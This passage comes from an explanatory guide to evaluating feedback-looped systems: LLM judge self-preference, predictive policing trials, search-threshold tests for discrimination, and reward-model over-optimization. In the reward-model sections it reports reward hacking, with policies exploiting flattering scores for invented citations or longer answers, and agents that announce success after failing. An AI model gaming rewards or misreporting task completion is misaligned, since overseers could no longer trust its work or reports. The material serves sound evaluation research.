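so a judge that is lenient towards everyone scores 1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, eight of 12 judges scored clearly above 1, mostly between 1.2 and 2.2. GPT-5 scored 20. Only 3% of its verdicts were wrong overall, so the ratio partly reflects how seldom other models' faulty code fooled it. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the effect was much smaller and statistically clear for only two judges.

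The other way is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answer with how outside judges ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so hiding the names offers little protection.

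The cause of this preference is less clear. Panickssery and colleagues linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that the evidence for this link is correlational, and that a model may rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it. The labels favour the judge's style in either case, but if style is the cause, another company's model that learned the same style would be no more neutral as a judge.

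*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the more advanced models were not less biased and were sometimes more biased. If a biased judge picks its own answer over a better one that a person wrote, a chatbot trained on the judge's choices will learn to move away from the better answer.

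Pombal, Rei and Martins report that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias on the instruction-following test but did not remove it. On medical answers, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, although two of the 12 judges, both from the Llama family, were noticeably harder on themselves than on others. The reference for the medical answers was a panel of five models, so errors that the panel shares don't appear in these figures.

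### Tag labels by origin

The easiest way to test for a loop is to record where each label came from and report a separate score for each origin. The invented results below are for a reward model tested on 10,000 pairs of answers.

| Who chose the preferred answer | Pairs | Agreement with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A person who saw no model's verdict | 1,000 | 66% |
| A person who saw a model's verdict first | 1,000 | 82% |
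| A judge model | 8,000 | 91% |
| All | 10,000 | 87.6% |

The total mostly measures agreement with the judge. Contamination explains only part of the gap between 91% and 66%, because people disagree with each other more than models do, and the human labelers may have received harder pairs. The evaluator can check by having people relabel a random sample of the judge's pairs without seeing its choices. The tags also help in training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) keeps human and model labels separate and uses the human labels to correct the model labels, which gave better results than mixing them.

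For police records, the important tag shows whether a resident reported an incident or officers discovered it on patrol, and whether a forecast had sent the patrol. For fraud, it distinguishes confirmed cases from past flags.

Tags don't capture influence that nobody recorded. For example, an annotator may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice as their own, or an investigator may have seen the fraud score before deciding. Tags also cover only the cases that were labeled, so even if people decided every label themselves, all of those labels can still come from cases the system selected.

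### Retrain from different starting data

If new data correct the system, two copies that start from different data should converge. The evaluator gives each copy a different starting set, lets it choose where to collect data or write its own labels for several rounds, and compares the results. In the urn with equal crime rates, a copy that starts with 60 red and 20 black balls will end near 75% for A, and one that starts with the counts reversed will end near 25%. In the lending example, a copy that starts at $\theta = 0$ stays there, while a copy that starts at any positive value goes to the maximum. The evaluator needs several runs from each start because a single pair can differ by chance.

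Old records alone aren't enough for this test, because they contain only what people found where the actual system sent them. If a copy would have sent a patrol elsewhere, the records don't show what that patrol would have found. The evaluator needs a simulation, or a live trial in which each copy controls its own region or share of customers. The test is easier for reward models, since a judge can label any pair of answers at any time.

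Agreement between the copies proves less than disagreement. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, both copies will eventually send every patrol to B, whatever they start with. Two reward models whose labels come from the same judge will also converge on that judge's preferences.

### Keep a frozen outside set

An outside set is a collection of cases, ideally chosen at random, that people labelled without the system's help. The team never trains on it and scores every new version against it. In the bank simulation, the original labels served as the outside set, showing a rate of 30% for older applicants when the internal figure was 5%. The warning sign is a growing gap between the scores on internal and outside labels.

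If the model's score on a frozen set falls, fraud may have changed since the team collected the cases, or retraining may have made the model worse. To find out which, the team can keep an old version of the model and test both it and the current one on a small new random audit. If both do worse than they used to, fraud has probably changed. If the old version now beats the new one, the labels used in retraining are a likely cause.

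Repeated use also weakens the set. A team that tries 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best on the set has started to fit it, even without training on it. The set may also have faults from before the system existed. Police records from the years before forecasting came from officers who already patrolled some districts more than others, so a forecast that reproduced those patrol patterns would score well.

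### Simulate with a known truth

In a simulation, the evaluator sets the true amount of crime or fraud, runs the real software on data generated from it, and compares the output with the truth. *FairSense* (2025), a method for testing systems over long periods, generates all the crimes in a city in advance and then sends extra police each day to the 50 locations with the highest predictions. The simulation has a record of every crime, including those that no officer discovers.

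Error in a simulation may rise because conditions are changing, so a rise alone does not prove that there is a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* simulated three forecasting systems in Baltimore and found that racial bias in the allocation of police grew in most scenarios. The exceptions were runs in which shifting crime patterns moved police attention from some neighbourhoods to others. The researchers did not extend the runs because they could not then have separated the effects of the loop from those of the shifting crime.

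A comparison run can separate the effect of the feedback loop from changes in crime patterns. The evaluator replays the same sequence of crimes but sends patrols at random, so the forecasts no longer affect the records. Any change in crime patterns affects both runs equally, so the difference between the runs comes from the loop.

The simulation can't reveal a route that its designer left out. If simulated residents call at the same rate whatever the police do, it will never show patrols changing the number of calls. If simulated officers record every crime they come across, the urn correction will look perfect. For judge models, programming tasks provide a known truth without invented data, but a judge that is unbiased about whether code runs may still favour its own tone when it compares two letters of condolence.

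## Compare scores with independent records and field trials

To find out how a system performs on real crime or fraud, an evaluator needs evidence that the system could not have shaped. That evidence can sometimes come from another organisation's records, or from a field trial that compares results with and without the system in use.

### Judging whether a record is independent

An outside record is most useful if the system's output can't change it and if it avoids the steps that make the usual labels doubtful. The label record already lists those steps, so the evaluator can list the steps behind the outside source and look for overlap. For example, insurance claims may miss the same burglaries as police reports, because an insurer may want a police report before it pays. Victims who never call the police would then be missing from both sources, and a district with low reporting would look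 safe in both. A survey that asks randomly chosen residents about break-ins doesn't depend on a victim calling the police, an officer writing a report or a clerk processing it.

| System | Outside record | What the two may still share | Faults of the outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary forecast | Survey of victims | The victim has to notice the break-in | Few victims per district, faulty memories |
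| Drug-crime forecast | Health survey | Very little | People hide drug use, and a national survey says little about one street |
| Child-welfare score | Hospital records of injuries | Doctors report some families to the agency | Many injuries are accidents |
| Card-fraud score | Fraud reports from other merchants | The cardholder has to notice the charge | Thieves may have got the card details later |

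A record with many random errors can still help if its errors are unrelated to the system's. Evaluators can then investigate the cases where the two disagree, although the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong.

### Drug use and drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a health survey to check police drug records in Oakland, California:

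1. They took a synthetic population of the city, a set of simulated residents with realistic demographics.
2. They used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.
3. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent patrols to each square.

Two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. Estimated drug use, however, was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated rates of drug use were similar across these groups.

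The even spread results partly from the method. The study applied national patterns to local residents, so its map could not show a neighbourhood where people used more drugs than their demographics suggest. But even if drug use in the two areas were ten times the estimate, a twentyfold gap in arrests would remain.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols discover extra crime, and added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm's estimated probability that most crime was in those places kept rising, much as in the urn model of Ensign and colleagues.

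PredPol replied that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study involved no actual predictions. Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data included reported incidents as well as arrests, and the study used drug crime because a health survey offered an outside measure of it. Lum argues that any uneven recording, whether by police or residents, would cause the same problem.

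Another objection is that people don't always take drugs at home. The study assumes that they commit drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* acknowledges. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at places such as parties and nightclubs. But a nightclub may be far from home, and so may the place where someone sells drugs. The study is therefore strong evidence that police records misrepresent drug use, but much weaker evidence about the forecasts of burglary and car theft that police forces bought.

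### Unequal reporting by victims in Bogotá

Vendors of predictive policing systems argue that victims' reports avoid the bias in arrest data. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents provided two rates for each of 19 districts: the share of people who had been victims of crime within six months (5% to 18%) and the share of victims who had told the police (13% to 33%).

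They simulated six years of crime from these rates and deleted the crimes that went unreported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the reports, then had it choose the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares it predicted would have the most crime on each of 189 days. They repeated this 50 times with new simulated crimes. The simulation included no crimes discovered by officers, so patrols could not affect the data.

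A model trained on all the crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district, but the model trained on reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, it chose only 20.4% of the correct number. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it chose 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. A simple moving average of past reports had similar errors.

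Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of selected squares closer to the truth, but the selected squares were often the wrong ones. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten burglaries, and by chance victims report none in one and three in the other. Dividing by the district's rate of 0.13 gives estimates of 0 and 23. The correction doesn't remove this noise because it uses the same rate for every square in the district.

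The survey's district estimates are also noisy. If the survey divided its sample evenly, each district had about 530 participants and perhaps 60 victims, so an estimated reporting rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. Chance could then explain much of the variation between districts. The simulation is good evidence of how such differences would affect a forecast, but the real differences in Bogotá may be smaller than the survey's estimates.

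An evaluator also can't guess which areas have the lowest reporting rates. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which assaults were reported most often when both people were Black, at 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Some might instead expect low reporting in mostly Black communities.

### A child-welfare score and hospital injuries

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. According to *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, the model behind the score predicts whether officials will place a child in foster care, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78. Officials' habits affect that label, so a high score could mean that a child is in danger or that the family resembles those from whom officials usually take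 children.

Hospital injury records come from doctors who don't see the score. The tool's developers found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries. This suggests that the score captures some real danger, but it doesn't show that parents caused the injuries. Poverty may raise both the risk of accidents and the chance of removal, and some families come to the agency's attention because a doctor reported them. Comparing rates of illnesses that abuse can't cause, such as childhood cancer, is a useful test. If high-scoring children also had more of those, the score might partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital visits.

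Medical records alone may not separate abused children from others very well. In the Medicaid study, a model trained only on insurance claims to predict abuse and neglect flagged 98.5% of positive cases but also 90.5% of negative ones. Its accuracy was 74.8%, and these figures imply that flagging every child would have been about 73% accurate.

### What a field trial adds

Even a perfect match with independent records would show only that a system predicts well, not that using it helps anyone. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending employment programmes to jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the quality of its recommendations hardly mattered. By contrast, using data to advise students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University.

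A trial also has to specify what the classifier is compared with. A police force that wants to buy forecasting software needs to know whether the software would prevent more crime than the force's own analysts, not just more than random patrols.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared human and algorithmic crime forecasts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Every day, an analyst and the algorithm behind PredPol each marked squares 150 metres wide as likely places for burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw then decided which map officers would use. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across the divisions.

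In the Southwest division, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Each forecast was scored on days when officers used the other map, so patrols were not following the forecast under test. In two English districts, where officers used neither map, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

To estimate the effect on crime, the researchers related each day's crime count to the minutes that officers spent in the marked squares.

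| Map in use | Change in crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | −0.98 | 0.43 |
| Analyst | −0.47 | 0.51 |

At average patrol levels, the first row amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, 7.4% fewer than with no patrols in the squares. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to such programmes, rates the method "Promising" but presents the 7.4% as an improvement over the analysts' patrols, which the paper did not find.

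The effect was statistically significant for the algorithm and not for the analysts, but this doesn't establish that the algorithm was better. The difference between the two effects is −0.51, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.43^2 + 0.51^2} = 0.67$$

so the 95% range runs from −1.8 to +0.8, which includes no difference and a modest advantage for the analysts.

The random draw also did not determine how long officers spent in the squares. They went there when they had time, and they have less time on days with many calls. Busy days would therefore have more crime and less patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing, which could explain some or all of the 7.4%.

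Comparing algorithm days directly with analyst days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, the researchers counted 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. If both effects in the table were correct, algorithm days would average only about a third of a crime fewer than analyst days, a difference that chance could easily hide in a trial of this length. The trial therefore supports the claim that the algorithm predicted recorded crime better than the analysts did, but it remains uncertain whether the algorithm prevented more crime.

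Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses.

### When patrols prevent the predicted crime

Patrols that prevent burglaries can make a forecast look less accurate than it is, just as protecting victims can make correct domestic abuse ratings look like false alarms. Suppose a forecast marks 1,000 squares on a map, and 200 of them would have a burglary without patrols. If patrols prevent the burglaries in half of those 200, the forecast's precision appears to be 10% instead of 20%. An evaluator might then choose a worse forecast that has a precision of 12% and whose squares nobody patrolled.

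The Los Angeles results fit this pattern. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's squares was 4.7% when officers were not using its map and 3.9% when they were. But the number of crimes fell only from 46 to 38, which could also be due to chance. Offences that officers discover on patrol have the opposite effect and can make a bad forecast look good.

The police can measure both the forecast's precision and the patrols' effect if they patrol a random half of the marked squares. In the example, 100 of the 500 squares without patrols would have a burglary, which gives the correct precision of 20%. If only 50 of the 500 patrolled squares had one, that would show that patrols prevented half of the burglaries.

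### Shreveport, Pittsburgh and Chicago

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial in 2012 with three pairs of similar districts. One district in each pair, chosen at random, sent extra patrols to blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime. The other sent them to places with recent crimes. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the model.

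A trial with only three pairs of districts could hardly have shown a benefit. Even if the model makes no difference, there is a one in eight chance that crime will fall more in the district using the model in all three pairs. The districts also didn't follow the plan. The monthly meetings to set a common strategy never took place, and the hours worked each month fell by more than 60% during the trial. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts under one command fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. But that command worked far more hours than the other and used different tactics, so RAND could not say what caused the drop.

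The forecasts may also have added little. The predicted hot spots changed so slowly that the police decided to run the model monthly instead of weekly, and a conventional map might have sent officers to many of the same blocks.

A patrol experiment in Pittsburgh had a clearer result. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes the experiment, explains that police presence probably affects reports of these offences less than reports of other crimes. The result is good evidence for patrolling hot spots but weaker evidence for complex forecasts, because a simple moving average captured more crime on average than the other models compared there, including the kind PredPol used.

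In 2013, Chicago had a list of about 400 people it forecast would be involved in gun violence, including Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record. A police commander visited his home to warn him not to commit further crimes. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot without random assignment. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the evaluation found no evidence of fewer homicides.

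People on the list were about as likely to become victims of a shooting as similar people who were not on it, but more likely to be arrested for one. The higher arrest rate could equally mean that the police used the list to find suspects, so an evaluator who used arrests as the label might have mistaken it for proof that the list worked.

### Plainfield and the position in 2026

The precision of under 0.5% that The Markup calculated for Plainfield in 2023 can't be compared directly with the 4.7% from Los Angeles. Precision is the share of forecasts that were correct, while the Los Angeles figure is recall, the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast. In Southwest, the forecasts that beat the analyst covered 40 squares a day for 117 days, or 4,680 forecasts in total, and captured 46 crimes, a precision of about 1%.

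A police force can't tell from low precision alone whether another method would have chosen better squares, so the comparison with analysts in Los Angeles is more informative.

PredPol has reported falls in crime of 8% to 30%, depending on the place and type of crime. Researchers connected with the company found more arrests at predicted locations, but no more than elsewhere after adjusting for the crime rate. Any errors in the crime records would affect that adjustment. Another study, cited in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, found no significant difference in arrest rates across racial and ethnic groups between treatment and control areas. If the control patrols also followed past crime reports, the treatment and control patrols could have the same bias.

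Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, and CrimeSolutions now lists the programme there as inactive. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021, while more departments than ever were using data-driven methods. Forecasting has continued in other forms, such as the knife-crime model in the West Midlands. In July 2026, the R Street Institute still described some applications' results as mixed and urged agencies to confirm that the tools work. The evidence that patrolling hot spots reduces crime is much stronger than the evidence that a complex forecast prevents more crime than an ordinary map.

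### Amsterdam's live pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare model on new applications before deciding whether to adopt it. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the city reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced the gap on past cases. In the 2023 live pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men.

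The city had wanted a model that was fairer and more effective than its caseworkers. It shelved the model because the bias had reversed and the hit rate was barely better than the caseworkers'. The bias correction had worked on past applications but not on new ones. The pilot could not show how much fraud the model would find, because the label was still "investigation worthy", but it gave the city enough evidence to drop the model before it went into regular use.

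### Comparing hit rates between groups

Evaluators often look for bias by comparing hit rates across groups. A group's hit rate is the share of its searches or investigations that find something, which is the precision within that group. If one group's hit rate is lower, officers may be searching its members on weaker evidence, but equal hit rates do not prove equal treatment.

Suppose officers stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups and can judge each driver's chance of carrying contraband correctly.

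| Chance of contraband | Drivers in group A | Officers search them? | Drivers in group B | Officers search them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | – | 50 | Yes |
| 40% | 100 | Yes | 0 | – |
| 20% | 100 | No | 50 | Yes |
| 1% | 800 | No | 900 | No |

Officers search 100 drivers from each group. They find contraband on 40 drivers from group A and, on average, 40 from group B (30 of those with a 60% chance of carrying it and 10 of those with a 20% chance). The search rates and hit rates are equal, even though officers search drivers with a 20% chance only if they are in group B. The drivers with a 60% chance raise group B's hit rate, which hides the lower threshold for searching that group.

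Differing hit rates can also suggest discrimination where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If all the white drivers above that threshold have a 75% chance and all the Black drivers above it have a 50% chance, the hit rates will differ even though officers apply the same rule to both groups.

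"The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination" introduces a threshold test. For each group, the test estimates how the chance of carrying contraband varies among drivers and how high that chance must be before officers search. The paper applies it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Searches found contraband at similar rates, 32% for white drivers and 29% for Black drivers, but the estimated search thresholds were 15% and 7%. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which on its own would suggest bias against white drivers. The test still estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers, at 6% compared with 9%.

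These thresholds depend on an assumed shape for the distributions, and a different shape could give different results. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) describes the test as based on a stylised model of how officers behave.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) presents a method that requires less modelling. If officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, Gaebler and Goel conclude that the group faces a lower threshold. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the ratio between the groups' numbers moves in only one direction as the chance of contraband rises. In the table above, the ratio of group B to group A falls from 1.1 to 0.5 to zero and then jumps, so the condition fails. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops.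 They applied the method to 2.8 million stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The method is inconclusive when search rates and success rates point to different conclusions, as in Raleigh.

If a classifier gives a numerical score, the evaluator can check it more directly by auditing a random sample of cases just above the threshold in each group and comparing how many are truly positive. In the table, the least suspicious drivers whom officers searched had a 40% chance of carrying contraband in group A and 20% in group B, a difference that the averages did not show. The tax audit study went further by using random audits to include people whom the agency had never selected. Both checks require a finding to mean the same thing in each group. If officers search some cars more thoroughly than others, even a comparison at the threshold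 will be misleading.

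## Test a reward model by the behaviour it trains

Training a policy on a reward model's scores tests the reward model in use. This is a harder test than most classifiers face. A fraud model mainly scores payments from people who know nothing about it, and thieves discover its weaknesses slowly. In RLHF, every training step makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the reward model is soon scoring answers that its own scores helped to produce. If it overrates some kind of answer, the policy will tend to produce more of that kind.

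### How a rare error becomes common

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its highest scores to the one answer in 1,000 that contains an impressive invented citation. Suppose also that the true quality of these flawed answers is three standard deviations below average. On randomly drawn pairs, this reward model would pick the better answer 99.8% of the time.

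The developer keeps a flawed answer whenever at least one of the *n* has the flaw, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. If $m_n$ is the average quality of the best of *n* ordinary answers, the average true quality of the chosen answer is

$$0.999^n\, m_n - 3\,(1 - 0.999^n)$$

The table assumes that the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve.

| Answers per prompt | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average true quality |
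|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

The reward model's own score rises from each row to the next, so a developer who watched only that score would keep increasing *n*.

Policy-gradient training, the usual kind in RLHF, is less sensitive to rare errors at first. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that each answer's influence on an update is proportional to how often the policy produces it. They prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the outcome. But the required rarity grows exponentially with training time, so a short run that looks fine doesn't guarantee that a longer one will.

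### Over-optimization in experiments

Over-optimization means that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Measuring it with human judgements is expensive because it takes so many. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

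The large model's score rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in true quality:

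$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

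For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the answers become less like those it learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the policy may learn to write far longer ones than any in that data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the scores would not make quality fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both have the same bell-shaped spread, an answer that scores four points above average is on average two points better, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

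Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for methods that drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

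The experiments that treat a model's scores as the truth leave out errors in human judgment. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good, and a policy can learn to exploit that too. The large and small reward models also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes that a person would have noticed.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, ask how far a developer should optimize with a given number of comparisons. They model the problem as choosing the best of many answers with incomplete information about which is better, and prove an upper limit on the average gain in true quality:

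$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 with $p = 1$ raises the limit only from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations. The paper recommends increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly $\log n - 1$, twice as many comparisons would then justify choosing from about twice as many answers. The rule only describes growth, so a developer can't use it to choose the starting *n*.

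To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained small ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the largest true gain at any *n*. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

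### What RewardBench 2 can predict

A developer can't train a policy with every available reward model, so benchmarks help narrow the choice. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and its final score gives each domain equal weight.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the designers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
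| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked |
| Maths | 183 | The result is correct | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as it should | A model applied written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It stays on the question | They had a model write off-topic alternatives |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Manual check |

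In the first five domains, a reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones. The Ties domain covers requests with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. If it gives "red" 5 points, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5, the order is right, but "red" and "green" are 2 points apart while "green" and "brown" are only 0.5 apart. Training on these scores would do more to make the policy say "red" instead of "green" than to make it avoid "brown".

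Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests.

Malik and colleagues got a different result with reinforcement learning. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's recipe to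 their own base model instead of using the published reward model directly.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily train a better policy. In its tests, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answers much steadier in length. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its benchmark scores with the quality of answers from both best-of-n sampling and trained policies, which most benchmarks don't do.

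Agents that operate computers are also hard to judge, because the reward model has to work out from a long record of screens and clicks whether the agent finished its task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 such records and tested 27 judge models on them. On the 284 hardest records, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The judges mostly erred by accepting runs in which the agent announced success but had failed. Training on those verdicts could teach an agent to announce success whether or not it had done the work.

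### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between the scores. In the simplest model of such training, each answer has its own adjustable log-odds, which change at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Take three equally likely answers. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank them correctly, but the second changes the policy only a fortieth as fast. Multiplying its scores by 40 would fix this example. It wouldn't help a reward model whose scores differ widely only between answers that the policy almost never writes.

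In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. The minimum training time needed for a given gain in true quality scales inversely with the cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long.

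They tested the idea by training reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also built an artificial reward model by shrinking the gaps between the scores used as the truth, without changing the order of the answers.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
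| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The second figure is negative partly because the comparison included the artificial model, which was perfectly accurate but built to train the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers tended to make the policy's true quality fall later in training, so a developer should measure accuracy on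 fresh answers from the policy they intend to train.

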